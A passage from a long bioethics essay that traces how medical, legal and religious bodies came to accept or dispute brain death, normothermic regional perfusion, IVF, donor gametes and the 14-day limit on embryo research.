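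*Defining Death Anew* (Clinton, 2025) describes two practical needs behind the proposal. The first was a way to end treatment. In 1968 doctors had no accepted way to take a living patient off a ventilator, and American courts did not establish that a family could make that decision until the case of Karen Ann Quinlan in 1976. Switching off the ventilator would not kill a patient who was already dead. The second need was for organs. Organs taken after the heart stopped had gone without blood, whereas a brain-dead donor's organs stay supplied until the surgeon removes them. The change also let surgeons take a beating heart without breaking the principle that the American lawyer John Robertson named the dead donor rule twenty years later.

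It is hard to say whether the burden on families and hospitals or the need for organs weighed more with the committee. Clinton takes the burden to be the main reason. But the medical school's dean, Robert Ebert, had asked Beecher to soften a draft because it read as though the committee wanted to redefine death to get organs.

The committee offered almost no argument that these patients are dead. It cited Pius XII, who had told anaesthetists in November 1957 that doctors need not use extraordinary means to prolong life, and that defining the moment of death was a task for medicine, not the Church. In 1970 Beecher distinguished the criteria for death, which he considered a technical matter, from its definition, which he thought belonged to philosophy and theology.

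The World Medical Association took its first position in the same month as the Harvard committee. Its Declaration of Sydney treated death as a gradual process in the cells of the body. The association considered it essential that doctors be certain the process had become irreversible, whatever machines they were using. It called the electroencephalogram the most helpful single aid and asked that two doctors with no part in the transplant determine the donor's death. The 1968 text did not name the brain as the deciding organ. In 1983 the association added the irreversible loss of all brain functions, which made its earlier position explicit without reversing it.

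### American law from Kansas to the Uniform Act

In 1970 Kansas became the first state to recognise brain death by statute. The transplant programme at the University of Kansas Medical Center had asked for the law because a Kansas court had affirmed the traditional circulatory definition of death in 1967 and the doctors wanted protection. The statute offered alternative definitions of death based on circulation and on the brain, and explicitly mentioned transplantation. Critics objected that this seemed to create two kinds of death, and that a patient might count as dead sooner because surgeons wanted the organs. Beecher opposed any legislation because he expected courts and statutes to hold back a fast-moving field.

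A Virginia case showed why the Kansas doctors were worried. In May 1968 Bruce Tucker, a Black man with a brain haemorrhage after a fall, reached the Medical College of Virginia. About twenty hours later a team under the surgeon Richard Lower removed his heart and kidneys for transplant. His family, who had not consented, sued for wrongful death. The doctors won *Tucker v. Lower* (1972) on the ground that Tucker had already died when his brain stopped working. Clinton counts this as the first time an American court accepted that definition of death.

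Some states copied Kansas, others wrote their own laws, and competing model laws appeared. In 1972 the lawyer Alexander Capron and the physician Leon Kass proposed a model law that left out transplantation and allowed brain criteria only where a machine had made the usual signs useless. In 1975 the American Bar Association proposed recognising only brain death, although doctors still pronounced most people dead by the heart and lungs. By 1980 state laws differed enough that a patient could in principle be legally dead in one state and alive in another.

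The body that had written the model law on organ donation published the Uniform Determination of Death Act in August 1980. The Act defines death as the irreversible loss of either circulation and breathing or "all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". In July 1981 the President's Commission endorsed the Act in its report *Defining Death*. This endorsement was the panel's American position on brain death, and it came almost thirteen years after the Harvard report.

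The commissioners had to choose how much of the brain must stop working for a person to be dead. The philosopher Robert Veatch argued that a person dies when they permanently lose consciousness, even if the body still breathes. The commissioners thought doctors could not diagnose that reliably enough, and feared that such a large break with tradition would reduce support for the law. At the other extreme, the neonatologist Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued that a brain that had stopped working might not be dead, and that death required its physical destruction. The commissioners replied that nobody requires the heart to be destroyed before declaring death in the ordinary way.

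The commissioners chose not to explain why the loss of the brain should amount to death, or how the two criteria in the Uniform Determination of Death Act fit together. They warned that philosophical debate could lead them down "arcane" paths and deter states from adopting the Act. Capron was the commission's executive director, and he and Kass had already argued in 1972 that legislators could set the standards for determining death without defining the concept. The American Medical Association and the American Bar Association dropped their own model laws in favour of the Act, which is now law in thirty-seven states.

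Clinton credits this rapid adoption to the drafters' silence on what death is. There is strong evidence that they stayed silent to win votes, since the commissioners gave that reason themselves. It is less clear that the silence helped, because the withdrawal of the rival models would have made almost any text easier to adopt. Still, doctors, lawyers and churches seem unlikely to have all endorsed a single theory of death.

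The neurologist James Bernat, with Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, criticised the drafters at the time. He argued that all death is brain death, and that a stopped heart matters because the brain cannot survive it. His proposed statute defined death this way and let doctors use a stopped heart as evidence only when no machine was supporting it. The commissioners called this an unnecessary break with tradition. Bernat accepted that the Act would work in most cases but insisted that a standard of death had to work in all of them.

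### Two Islamic councils

The Qur'an does not specify the bodily signs of death. Classical jurists understood death as the soul's departure from the body, which nobody can see, so they listed outward signs such as limp feet and sunken temples. Modern jurists had to decide whether to count brain death as one of these signs.

Supporters of recognizing brain death drew on an old rule in Islamic homicide law. If an attacker cuts a man's throat, the victim's body may still jerk, but jurists treated him as already dead, so a second attacker who struck him was not his killer. A symposium of doctors and jurists in Kuwait applied this comparison to brain death in January 1985, and the International Islamic Fiqh Academy accepted its conclusion in Amman in October 1986. Under the academy's resolution, a person is legally dead if the heart and breathing have stopped irreversibly, or if all brain functions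 have stopped irreversibly and specialists find that the brain has begun to decompose. In the second case, doctors may remove the ventilator even if the heart is still beating.

The Muslim World League's academy, meeting in Mecca in October 1987, agreed with only part of this answer. It allowed doctors to remove the ventilator once three specialists had confirmed that the brain had permanently stopped working, but it held that the patient died only when the heart and breathing then stopped. Jurists on this side relied on the maxim that doubt does not override certainty. They reasoned that the patient was certainly alive before, and that a beating heart leaves room for doubt that he has died.

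The two rulings give the same guidance to a family deciding whether to turn off life support. They differ on when a widow's waiting period begins, who inherits if a relative dies in the interval and, most importantly, whether surgeons may remove a heart that is still beating. Some governments did not follow the stricter ruling. Saudi hospitals obtain organs from brain-dead donors even though the League's academy, which issued that ruling, is in Mecca. Iran's parliament approved organ donation from brain-dead patients in 2000.

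### The Chief Rabbinate and its opponents

The Talmud allows rescuers to dig on the Sabbath, when digging is normally forbidden, to save the life of a person buried under a collapsed building. To find out whether the victim is alive, they check as far as the nose, and if there is no breath, they stop. The council of Israel's Chief Rabbinate based its ruling of 3 November 1986 on this passage. It held that death is the end of breathing, and that a patient on a ventilator is dead if doctors can show that breathing will never return because the brain stem is destroyed.

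The Rabbinate required doctors to know the cause of the injury, establish that all natural breathing had stopped, and prove the damage to the brain stem both by clinical examination and by an objective test, such as one that records the brain stem's response to sound. These findings had to persist for at least twelve hours under full treatment. The Rabbinate also wanted its own representative on the hospital committee that determined death.

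The doctors and the health ministry refused to let rabbis take part in a medical diagnosis, and hospitals went ahead with heart transplants without the Rabbinate's supervision. Many observant families therefore had a ruling that permitted donation in principle but no hospital that met its conditions. Israel's parliament broke the deadlock in March 2008 with a law that made instrument tests compulsory and created a committee of doctors, rabbis and ethicists to certify the physicians who may determine brain death. The Rabbinate had taken eighteen years to reach its ruling, and putting it into practice took another twenty-one.

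Other leading Orthodox authorities, including Shlomo Zalman Auerbach and Yosef Shalom Elyashiv in Jerusalem, forbade surgeons to take organs while the heart was beating. They followed the medieval commentator Rashi, who explained that rescuers in the Talmudic passage check the nose because a heartbeat is sometimes too faint to feel at the chest. On that reading, breath is only evidence of life, and a heart that is plainly beating is better evidence. Supporters of the brain-death standard cite the Mishnah, the older layer of the Talmud, which counts a beheaded animal as dead even while its body twitches. They argue that a patient whose brain stem has been destroyed is in effect beheaded.

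The comparison led to an experiment. Auerbach had pointed out that some brain-dead women carried pregnancies for weeks, while a Talmudic passage implied that a fetus dies before its mother. In 1992 Israeli researchers cut off the head of a pregnant sheep, kept its body functioning on a ventilator and delivered a live lamb. Auerbach conceded that a pregnancy did not prove the mother was alive, but he still doubted that doctors' tests could show that the whole brain had died. In January 2011 the London Beth Din, the rabbinical court of Britain's largest Orthodox movement, also decided in favour of defining death by the heart.

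### The Holy See and its Catholic critics

Pius XII had left the question to doctors, so the Holy See had no answer of its own. In 1985 the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, a body of scientists who advise the pope, concluded that a person is dead once the brain has irreversibly lost all its functions. Its members cannot teach on the Church's behalf, so the Holy See did not have a position until John Paul II's speech of August 2000, thirty-two years after the Harvard report.

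In Catholic teaching the soul makes the body one living whole, and death is the separation of soul and body. John Paul said that no scientific technique can observe this separation directly, but that doctors can identify biological signs of it. On the view that the body's unity depends on the brain, the complete and irreversible end of all brain activity could be such a sign. He said this criterion, "if rigorously applied", did not seem to conflict with a sound understanding of the person. A doctor who relied on it could have moral certainty, meaning enough confidence to act rightly without absolute proof.

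The weak point is the claim that the body's unity depends on the brain. In 1998 Alan Shewmon, an American paediatric neurologist and a Catholic who had once defended brain death, collected about 175 cases in which the body had survived at least a week after diagnosis. One boy, diagnosed at four, was still on a ventilator more than fourteen years later. His body had grown, healed wounds and fought off infections. Shewmon concluded that the body does not need the brain to integrate itself.

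In a December 2008 report, most members of George W. Bush's bioethics council accepted his evidence that some brain-dead bodies stay integrated. They still held that the patients were dead, arguing that a living organism must be able to act on its surroundings to meet its own needs, at a minimum by being conscious or trying to breathe. A second commission therefore kept the federal position of 1981 but changed the reason for it.

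At the Vatican the argument continued after the pope's speech. Shewmon and other critics took part in a meeting of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in February 2005. The academy did not publish the proceedings, and some critics later published their papers elsewhere. A second meeting in September 2006 included more neurologists and firmly endorsed brain death. In September 2008 the Vatican newspaper, *L'Osservatore Romano*, ran a front-page article by the historian Lucetta Scaraffia that questioned the standard, and the pope's spokesman said the article did not express Church teaching. Two months later Benedict XVI told a transplant congress, without mentioning the brain, that surgeons may take vital organs only from the dead and that caution must prevail where certainty is lacking.

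No pope has withdrawn the position John Paul II took in 2000, so it counts as settled. But it rests on a speech, and it accepts brain death only when all brain activity has ended. In February 2024 a group of Catholic doctors and scholars argued that current American tests do not establish this, and that rejecting the tests is therefore consistent with what he taught.

### How widely the standard is accepted

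In 2001 Capron described brain death as "well settled yet still unresolved". The panel's record supports "well settled". The World Medical Association accepted the standard in 1968, the President's Commission in 1981, and the Fiqh Academy and the Chief Rabbinate within a month of each other in 1986. The panel therefore reached consensus in November 1986, and the Holy See joined in 2000. The Southern Baptist Convention appears to have adopted no resolution on brain death.

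Most countries have also accepted brain death. In 2002 the neurologist Eelco Wijdicks found guidelines for diagnosing it in 70 of the 80 countries he surveyed. In 2020 Ariane Lewis and colleagues reached contacts in 136 countries and found protocols in 83 of them. The share was probably lower in the later study because it included more poor countries, which often lack intensive care.

These counts overstate the agreement, because countries define brain death differently. British doctors need to show only that the brain stem has permanently stopped working, while the American statute requires that the whole brain has. Wijdicks also found large differences in how many doctors must agree and in how they test breathing. The counts therefore measure acceptance of the general idea that a patient with a heartbeat can be dead.

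The public is less settled on brain death than hospitals are. In *An Investigation into the Public's Attitude Toward Opting out of Brain Death*, Ludka, Hurse and Brummett (2025) cite an earlier survey in which 28.1% of Americans believed that brain-dead people can still hear what happens around them. To test whether explaining the facts would remove objections, they showed 1,386 American adults a two-minute video on brain death in late 2023 and then quizzed them. Respondents answered an average of 4.4 out of five questions correctly.

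Respondents then read about a brain-dead patient whose family insisted that death comes only when the heart stops. Although 81.1% correctly said that the patient was dead under American law, 41.9% agreed that the hospital should have to continue treatment if the family rejected the diagnosis. Fewer wanted such treatment for themselves (24.4%) or for a relative (27.3%). Many respondents thus seem to have been defending other families' right to disagree rather than disputing the diagnosis. They came from a paid online panel and had just read the family's objection, which may have raised the 41.9% figure, but misunderstanding alone can't account for it.

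### The attempt to revise the Uniform Act

Some American families have taken their disagreement to court. The best-known case began in December 2013, when doctors in Oakland, California, declared thirteen-year-old Jahi McMath dead after complications from throat surgery. Her family moved her to New Jersey, where a patient with a religious objection can refuse a declaration of brain death and hospitals must continue treatment until the heart stops. She remained on a ventilator until June 2018. During that time she went through puberty, which depends on hormones controlled by the hypothalamus, a region deep inside the brain.

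The Uniform Act requires every function of the brain to have stopped, but the standard bedside tests do not examine the hypothalamus, which still releases hormones in many patients who meet the tests' criteria for brain death. Doctors who follow accepted practice may therefore be declaring people dead who do not meet the law's literal requirement.

In 2020 the Uniform Law Commission, which had drafted the Act under an earlier name, began work on a revision. It considered replacing "irreversible" with "permanent", and requiring the loss of only consciousness, breathing and brain stem reflexes, which doctors can test, instead of all brain functions. Supporters wanted the law to match medical practice. Opponents replied that if doctors could not show what the law required, they should improve their tests or stop declaring such patients dead.

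The commission also considered extending New Jersey's right to opt out to the whole country. According to Ludka and colleagues, the Catholic Medical Association supported this on grounds of religious freedom and other advocates cited the risk of wrong diagnoses or the family's right to due process, while the American Society of Transplant Surgeons and several state hospital associations opposed it. New York and California already require hospitals to give objecting families some time, though not indefinite treatment.

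The drafting committee paused its work in the autumn of 2023 because its members and advisers could not agree, and the 1980 wording remains in force. The Uniform Law Commission wrote the rule that the President's Commission had endorsed, so its review reopened the federal position thirty-nine years after it was issued. The drafters said they still hoped that "mid-level principles" would emerge, somewhere between pure philosophy and medical detail, like those that had won agreement on the Act in 1980. Clinton believes this middle ground is shrinking and that any successful revision will have to say what death is. The failed attempt can also support the opposite view, that a revision should avoid that question, because disagreements about the concept of death divided the participants in 2023.

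In October 2023, without waiting for the lawyers, the American Academy of Neurology and three other medical societies published a joint guideline for adults and children. It allows doctors to declare brain death even if the hypothalamus is still releasing hormones. The guideline gave hospitals a clear rule, but it also made explicit the mismatch with the statute that the Catholic critics attacked four months later.

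### Normothermic regional perfusion

The newest dispute concerns donors whose hearts have stopped. Many dying patients have severe brain injuries but are not brain-dead. If the family decides to end life support, doctors can withdraw it, wait for the heart to stop, declare death and then let surgeons remove organs. This is called donation after circulatory death. In the United States, the number of these donors rose from 943 in 2010 to 7,283 in 2024, or 43% of all deceased donors, according to a board paper from the Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which runs the American organ system (OPTN, 2026).

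The legal basis for this practice depends on what "irreversible" means. A heart that stopped a few minutes ago could often be restarted, so its stopping is not strictly irreversible. Defenders say the stopping need only be permanent, meaning that the heart will not restart by itself and nobody is going to restart it. In 2026 OPTN announced that its board had approved a uniform minimum wait of five minutes between the end of circulation and the start of organ recovery, and a formal procedure for anyone worried about the patient's safety to halt the process.

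Normothermic regional perfusion (NRP) challenges the idea of permanence. After doctors declare death, surgeons connect the body to a pump that sends warm, oxygenated blood through the organs. This keeps the organs in better condition and can restart the heart inside the donor's chest. Before starting the pump, they close off the vessels that lead to the brain. Abdominal NRP restores blood flow only to organs such as the liver and kidneys. The thoraco-abdominal version also includes the heart and lungs. Surgeons in Spain and France routinely use the abdominal version.

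Critics say NRP reverses the loss of circulation on which doctors declared death. "It's taking organs from people who are no longer dead," the bioethicist Lainie Friedman Ross told NPR (*An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'*, 2026). The American College of Physicians had called for a pause in 2021 on similar grounds. Defenders reply that the donor stays dead because no blood reaches the brain. Critics answer that the surgeons themselves are keeping the blood out.

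This argument depends on the question that the drafters of 1980 left open. If Bernat was right that a stopped heart counts as death only because it kills the brain, then pumping blood to the liver does not bring anyone back. If the loss of circulation is death in its own right, as the Act's wording suggests, restoring it is much harder to justify. The Act does not settle which reading is correct, because it lists the criteria side by side without connecting them.

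Surgeons also found that the block on blood flow to the brain sometimes fails. In March 2025 the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA, 2025), which oversees the network, objected that NRP methods varied between organisations and lay outside the network's policies. The network set up a working group that October at HRSA's direction. In November OPTN's *Ensuring Safety and Reliability in Normothermic Regional Perfusion Protocols* (2025) alerted members to verified cases in which blood had returned to the brain. The network called these cases "extremely rare" and attributed them to faulty clamps, unusual anatomy and small side vessels that surgeons had not noticed.

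In May 2026 the network's president, John Magee, set out the safeguards in OPTN's *Update on Normothermic Regional Perfusion*. Surgeons should close the vessels leading to the head, then cut them and let them drain, so that blood leaking past a clamp runs out instead of building up pressure towards the brain. They must not give paralysing drugs, which could hide a movement or an attempt to breathe. A donor who shows any sign of life must go back to the original medical team's care at once. Magee said these steps were not yet formal policy.

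The board approved the first phase of national NRP rules on 6 November 2026, to take effect on 6 December. NPR reported that the rules require surgeons to open the vessels to the brain as well as clamp them, and advise against paralysing drugs, which is weaker than Magee's "must not" if NPR's wording is exact. Claire Morgan, a transplant surgeon who reported signs of life in some NRP donors, told NPR that the rules add little, and other critics said that most surgeons already did both steps. Raymond Lynch, who directs transplantation at HRSA, defended opening the vessels as a safeguard in case the clamps fail, and called NRP safe if surgeons do it properly.

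In preparing the rules, the network addressed safety but not the definition of death. The section on the definition of death in OPTN's *Response to Questions from the Community* covers vented vessels, paralysing drugs and signs of life, but does not explain why the donor is still dead once the pump starts. Commenters on the rules for circulatory death had asked how death stays permanent under NRP. The responsible committee ruled the request out of scope and pointed to a future consultation on NRP.

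In July 2026 the working group discussed whether its policy should use the term "authorization" or "informed consent". The minutes, OPTN's *Normothermic Regional Perfusion (NRP) Workgroup* (2026), record legal counsel's advice that informed consent applies only to the living, and that NRP donors are legally dead. Permission for donation works more like a will, which authorises others to act after a death. The law therefore requires no separate permission for NRP, although the working group decided to list what families must be told about it.

 

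Robert Truog, a Harvard doctor who has long argued that valid consent should replace the dead donor rule, had attended the group's June meeting, according to OPTN. The group still drafted its policy assuming that the rule holds and that NRP complies with it.

Capron's description therefore fits the ordinary case better than it fits NRP. When a ventilated patient's brain has stopped working, American hospitals have done much the same thing for over forty years, even as the theory behind it changed. With NRP, the surgeons' next step depends on the theory. The network had twice promised in writing to let the public comment on any NRP policy before the board voted, but the board adopted the first phase as an emergency measure without public comment.

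## IVF and research on embryos

The first ruling on IVF came twenty-two years before the first IVF baby was born, whereas hospitals had brain-dead patients on ventilators before anybody had a rule for such patients.

### Before the first birth

The Vatican came to the subject through artificial insemination, in which a doctor places sperm in the womb with an instrument. Pius XII (1949), in *The Holy Father Condemns Artificial Insemination*, told Catholic doctors to rule it out, although he allowed instruments that helped a natural act to reach its purpose. Pius XII (1956), in *Discours du Pape Pie XII aux participants au deuxième Congrès mondial*, told delegates to a world congress on fertility on 19 May that they must reject attempts at human fertilisation "in vitro" as immoral and absolutely illicit. Nobody had yet convincingly achieved in vitro fertilisation even in rabbits.

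He sympathized with infertile couples and said that childlessness could threaten a marriage. But he held that a child should be the fruit of the couple's union, and that nobody may separate the biology of procreation from the spouses' personal relationship. He believed marriage gives spouses a right to the natural acts that can produce a child, but not to the child itself.

This counts as a waiting time of zero. But Pius's statement was only one sentence in a speech, and not every Catholic considered the matter settled. In August 1978, weeks before his election as John Paul I, Cardinal Albino Luciani said he saw no reason to depart from Pius's rule but had no right to condemn the parents of the first IVF baby.

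British scientists rejected IVF for quite different reasons. In 1969 the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards and the Oldham gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe reported the first stages of fertilising human eggs in a dish. Two years later, according to *Species Choice and Model Use*, they announced that they had grown blastocysts, the hollow balls of cells that embryos form after about five days. In February 1971 they asked the Medical Research Council, then the main British funder of medical research, for long-term support, but the council refused.

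The Medical Research Council at first wanted to recruit both Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe, which complicates the later story of two mavericks against a timid establishment. The embryologist Martin Johnson, the sociologist Sarah Franklin and two colleagues went through the archives for *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support* (2010). Their summary for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity, explains that the council offered the two men posts, laboratories and twenty research beds at its new clinical centre in London. Edwards preferred Cambridge, which had no academic department of obstetrics, so he had to compete for a grant.

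Some referees worried about the safety of patients so far from hospital support. They feared the babies would be abnormal and wanted experiments on other primates first. All but one thought it much more important to limit births than to treat infertility. Several critics disliked the publicity the pair had sought. Only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo.

The council refused on ethical grounds, but its concerns were mostly about the women and their future children. It abandoned the policy after eight years, following two healthy births from seven pregnancies, which the researchers consider surprisingly thin evidence. They also point out that Edwards had spent years prompting public debate about the ethics of his work. This case therefore doesn't fit the usual complaint that ethics can only react to science.

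### IVF for a married couple

After Louise Brown's birth, other infertile couples wanted to know whether they could use IVF too. In the United States, the answer took nine months. The US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare could not fund IVF research without advice from its Ethics Advisory Board, which became the sitting federal ethics commission when the first national commission closed in 1978. The board already had an application from Vanderbilt University when the department's secretary, Joseph Califano, asked it that September to consider IVF in general.

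The Ethics Advisory Board held eleven public hearings and received over two thousand letters and cards. In *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer*, completed on 4 May 1979, the Board agreed that the human embryo deserves "profound respect" but not necessarily the full rights of a person. It noted how many embryos die in ordinary reproduction (one study estimated that only 37% of fertilised eggs end in a live birth) and concluded that some losses were acceptable in helping infertile couples. It would allow doctors to transfer an embryo only if the egg and sperm came from a lawfully married couple.

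The members found the research "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", by which they meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted". This weaker sense probably made it easier for the doctors, lawyers and ethicists to agree, who included the Catholic moral theologian Richard McCormick.

The board declined to advise how much money, if any, the government should spend, and the government spent nothing. Califano left office that summer, his successors did not act on the report, and in 1980 the department let the board lapse. Since the rules still required the board's review, nobody could approve an application until Congress removed the requirement in 1993. Pierre Soupart, the Vanderbilt researcher whose proposal had started the inquiry, died in 1981 without receiving the grant. Doctors in Norfolk, Virginia, delivered the first American IVF baby that December, without federal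 money. By the ten-year rule, the board's position settled in nine months, but it had almost no effect on the government that had asked for it.

#### The Egyptian fatwa and the Fiqh Academy

Gad al-Haq, then Egypt's grand mufti, issued the first widely influential Muslim ruling on IVF in Cairo on 23 March 1980, twenty months after Louise Brown's birth. The anthropologist Inhorn's *Making Muslim Babies* credits the ruling to the head of Al-Azhar, a major religious university in Egypt, but Gad al-Haq did not take that post until 1982. Egypt's first IVF clinic opened six years after the ruling, so its doctors had religious rules to follow from the start.

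Under those rules a doctor may fertilise a wife's egg with her husband's sperm, if there is a medical reason, and return the embryo to her womb. No third person may supply sperm, an egg, an embryo or a womb. The permission lasts only as long as the marriage, so a widow cannot use her dead husband's sperm. The couple may freeze spare embryos for a later attempt. Inhorn found that later Sunni fatwas upheld all the main points.

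In Resolution 16 of October 1986, eight years after the first IVF birth, the International Islamic Fiqh Academy permitted only two of seven fertilization methods, those in which the egg, sperm and womb all belonged to one couple. It forbade the other five partly because they could cause confusion over who a child's parents were.

The hardest case was a man with two wives, one of whom could produce eggs but not carry a child. The Muslim World League's academy in Mecca allowed the other wife to carry the embryo in 1984, but withdrew the permission a year later because she might also conceive naturally, and nobody could then be sure which wife's egg had produced which child. The Fiqh Academy prohibited the practice from the start. Its jurists had taken eight years to rule, so they could learn from the Mecca academy's reversal.

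#### Rabbis and doctors

Rabbis disagreed about IVF at first. Eliezer Waldenberg, a leading authority in Jerusalem, opposed it in the early 1980s, partly because he doubted that a child conceived outside the body would have legal parents. Ovadia Yosef and others permitted it for married couples, and their view prevailed. Israel's first IVF baby arrived in 1982. The state later paid for treatment until a woman had two children by IVF, and Inhorn describes Orthodox women in some clinics supervising laboratory staff to make sure the right eggs and sperm are combined. The Chief Rabbinate's council appears to have adopted no formal position on IVF.

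Medical societies took about as long as the Fiqh Academy to reach a position on IVF. An ethics committee of the American Fertility Society approved it in 1986, and the World Medical Association accepted it as a treatment for infertility in October 1987, a little over nine years after the first IVF birth. In 2006 the association replaced its 1987 statement with a fuller one on assisted reproduction that still accepted IVF.

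### The argument of Donum Vitae

The Vatican set out its reasons in full in the Congregation for the Doctrine of the Faith's *Instruction on Respect for Human Life in Its Origin*, known as *Donum Vitae*, which was dated 22 February 1987 and published on 10 March. The Los Angeles Times' *Vatican Condemns Human Artificial Reproduction* described it as an all-out attack on the previous decade's advances and reported that it called on governments to outlaw the procedures.

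The Congregation judged any technique by two values, the life of the embryo and the special way in which married people pass on life. It did not object to IVF for being artificial. It took no philosophical position on when the soul is present, but asked how a human individual could fail to be a human person, and concluded that everyone must treat the embryo as a person from conception. Clinics usually fertilised several eggs and destroyed or froze the spare embryos, and the Congregation condemned this on the same grounds as abortion.

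The Congregation then put that objection aside and considered a couple who use only their own egg and sperm and lose no embryos. Theologians called this the "simple case", and many thought it permissible. The Congregation's argument against it relied on a principle that Pius XII had stated and Paul VI had used against contraception in 1968. Under this principle, sex between spouses both unites them and is open to new life, and nobody may deliberately separate these two meanings. The Congregation reasoned that if contraception is wrong because it excludes procreation from the union, IVF is also wrong because it achieves procreation without the union. It added that the child then begins as the product of a technique, in the power of doctors and biologists, when parents and child should be equals.

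Defenders of the simple case replied that a marriage should be judged as a whole, and that a loving couple who have tried for years to conceive are still the source of their child when a doctor helps. The Congregation answered that each procedure must be judged on its own, and that the marriage cannot make it good.

This reply persuades only people who already accept that the two meanings belong together in every act, and many Catholics who use contraception do not. *The reception of the Instruction Donum vitae* records that critics mostly accepted the condemnations of using donors and of destructive experiments, but that the ban on IVF between spouses was the "rock of scandal". The argument about spare embryos spread much further because it doesn't depend on a theory of sex. Southern Baptists later adopted it without the rest of the Catholic case.

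The Congregation softened its verdict by considering IVF between spouses less grave than conception outside marriage and by saying that parents must welcome every child, however conceived, as a gift. A second instruction in 2008, *Dignitas Personae*, repeated the ban.

### Donated eggs and sperm

Even with IVF, some couples may need a donor's egg or sperm to conceive. Most Sunni jurists regard this as equivalent or close to *zina* (adultery and other illicit sex), and they object that it leaves the child's descent uncertain. Clinics largely follow this view. Inhorn cites a 1990s survey of 62 countries that found no sperm donation in any of the Muslim ones, including Iran.

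Most Shia authorities agreed with the Sunnis until Ayatollah Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, issued a fatwa allowing donation, which *Religious aspects of assisted reproduction* dates to 1999. He reasoned that *zina* requires physical intercourse, which laboratory fertilization does not involve. He based descent on genes, so a child conceived with donor sperm inherits from the donor, and the husband who raises the child is like an adoptive father.

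This keeps lineage clear but can complicate family life. Clarke, an anthropologist who interviewed clerics and doctors in Lebanon, points out that a girl conceived with donor sperm would have to veil in front of the man who brought her up. Families can avoid the veiling requirement through other rules of Islamic law, such as the rule that breastfeeding creates kinship.

Khamenei's fatwa divided Shia clerics as well. Muhammad Husayn Fadlallah, Lebanon's most prominent Shia cleric, accepted donor eggs but not donor sperm. In Iraq, Ali al-Sistani and Muhammad Sa'id al-Hakim advised caution and thought donation most likely unacceptable. Some clerics wanted the husband to marry the egg donor for a few days, since Shia law recognises temporary marriage and lets a man have more than one wife. Khamenei and Fadlallah dropped this condition, which mattered because donors are often the wife's sisters,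 and a man may not marry two sisters at once.

Under a law Iran's parliament passed in 2003, as Inhorn describes it, a couple may use a donor's egg if the husband temporarily marries the donor, but they may not use another man's sperm, because a wife cannot have two husbands. They may accept an embryo from another married couple, although it was conceived with another man's sperm. Debate has continued since. Many Shia scholars now forbid sperm donation, according to *Exploring Muslim Communities’ Experiences and Barriers While Accessing Assisted Reproductive Technologies*, and the experts in *Challenges of Egg, Sperm, and Embryo Donation* complain that Iranian law gives no clear guidance on donors whose religion differs from the couple's.

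Summaries tend to oversimplify these positions. A table in *Use of in vitro fertilization* lists Sunni Islam as accepting surrogacy, although both the Egyptian fatwa and the Fiqh Academy forbid it. The paper describes the table as provisional.

The greater weight that Shia jurists give to individual reasoning explains the variety among them better than it explains Khamenei's conclusion, which depends on what counts as adultery. Patients' attitudes may matter as much as jurists' rulings. Inhorn interviewed nearly five hundred couples in Egypt and Lebanon, and most considered donation forbidden. One Egyptian woman told her that a mother could never feel that a donor's child was hers. According to Clarke, Shia couples in Lebanon who used donors kept it completely secret.

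Outside Islam, positions on donors vary widely. The Vatican rejects donors because it holds that spouses have the right to become parents only through each other. Moshe Feinstein ruled in 1959 that insemination with a stranger's sperm was not adultery, which infuriated other Orthodox rabbis. Inhorn reports that most conservative rabbis in Israel prefer sperm from non-Jewish donors, partly so that half-siblings in a small country don't marry by accident. The Ethics Advisory Board excluded donors from the research it approved. The World Medical Association allows donation under conditions and leaves much to national law. The Southern Baptist Convention and the Chief Rabbinate appear to have no formal position.

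### The 14-day rule

IVF also gave scientists living human embryos outside the body for the first time. John Paul II condemned experiments on embryos in a speech to the Pontifical Academy of Sciences in October 1982, a little over four years after Louise Brown's birth, and *Donum Vitae* allowed only those meant to help the embryo itself. In 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board had accepted research meant to make IVF safer, as long as nobody kept an embryo alive for more than 14 days after fertilisation, when an embryo normally finishes implanting in the womb.

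Britain made that number famous. In 1982 the government appointed a committee of sixteen under the Oxford philosopher Mary Warnock to propose rules for the whole field. *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (Franklin, 2019) reconstructs the committee's crucial meeting on 9 November 1983 from newly released files. Fifteen members spent that whole day on embryo research.

The scientific case came mainly from Anne McLaren, the committee's senior biologist. For about two weeks, most of an embryo's cells are developing into the placenta and membranes. Then a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form. Until then the embryo can still split into twins, so it is hard to say that one particular individual exists. It also has no nerve cells, so it cannot feel pain.

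These facts were compatible with several limits. The Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists suggested 17 days, when the nervous system starts to develop. The British Medical Association preferred 14, and the Medical Research Council favoured the end of implantation. Warnock wanted a fixed number of days instead of a stage of development because anyone can count days and a regulator can check them. Franklin calls the result a settlement, meaning that people with different convictions could all use the same piece of biology as a boundary, although other biology would have justified a different one.

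The committee went against most of the letters it received, which ran about fifty to one against embryo research. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, counts 695 submissions from the public and nearly three hundred from organisations and specialists, and finds no clear account of how the members weighed them. She thinks their approach was broadly utilitarian, which would have favoured evidence about benefits over claims that an embryo is inviolable. The letters were also a poor guide to public opinion, because people who object are more likely to write. Franklin thinks it is unclear what most British people thought in 1982.

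The committee's members never agreed among themselves either. They voted thirteen to three to accept research on spare embryos, but only nine to seven to accept creating embryos for research.

### Six years to a law

The Warnock report came out in July 1984, and Parliament seemed set to reject it. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 for a bill from Enoch Powell, a veteran right-wing politician, that would have banned all research on IVF embryos. The bill's opponents used parliamentary procedure to delay it until it ran out of time.

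Scientists and patients then set up a campaign called Progress, the forerunner of the Progress Educational Trust, and promoted the word "pre-embryo" for the embryo in its first fourteen days. Critics said the word assumed the conclusion it was used to argue for. Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the eventual turnaround to the scientists' united front and growing divisions among their religious opponents.

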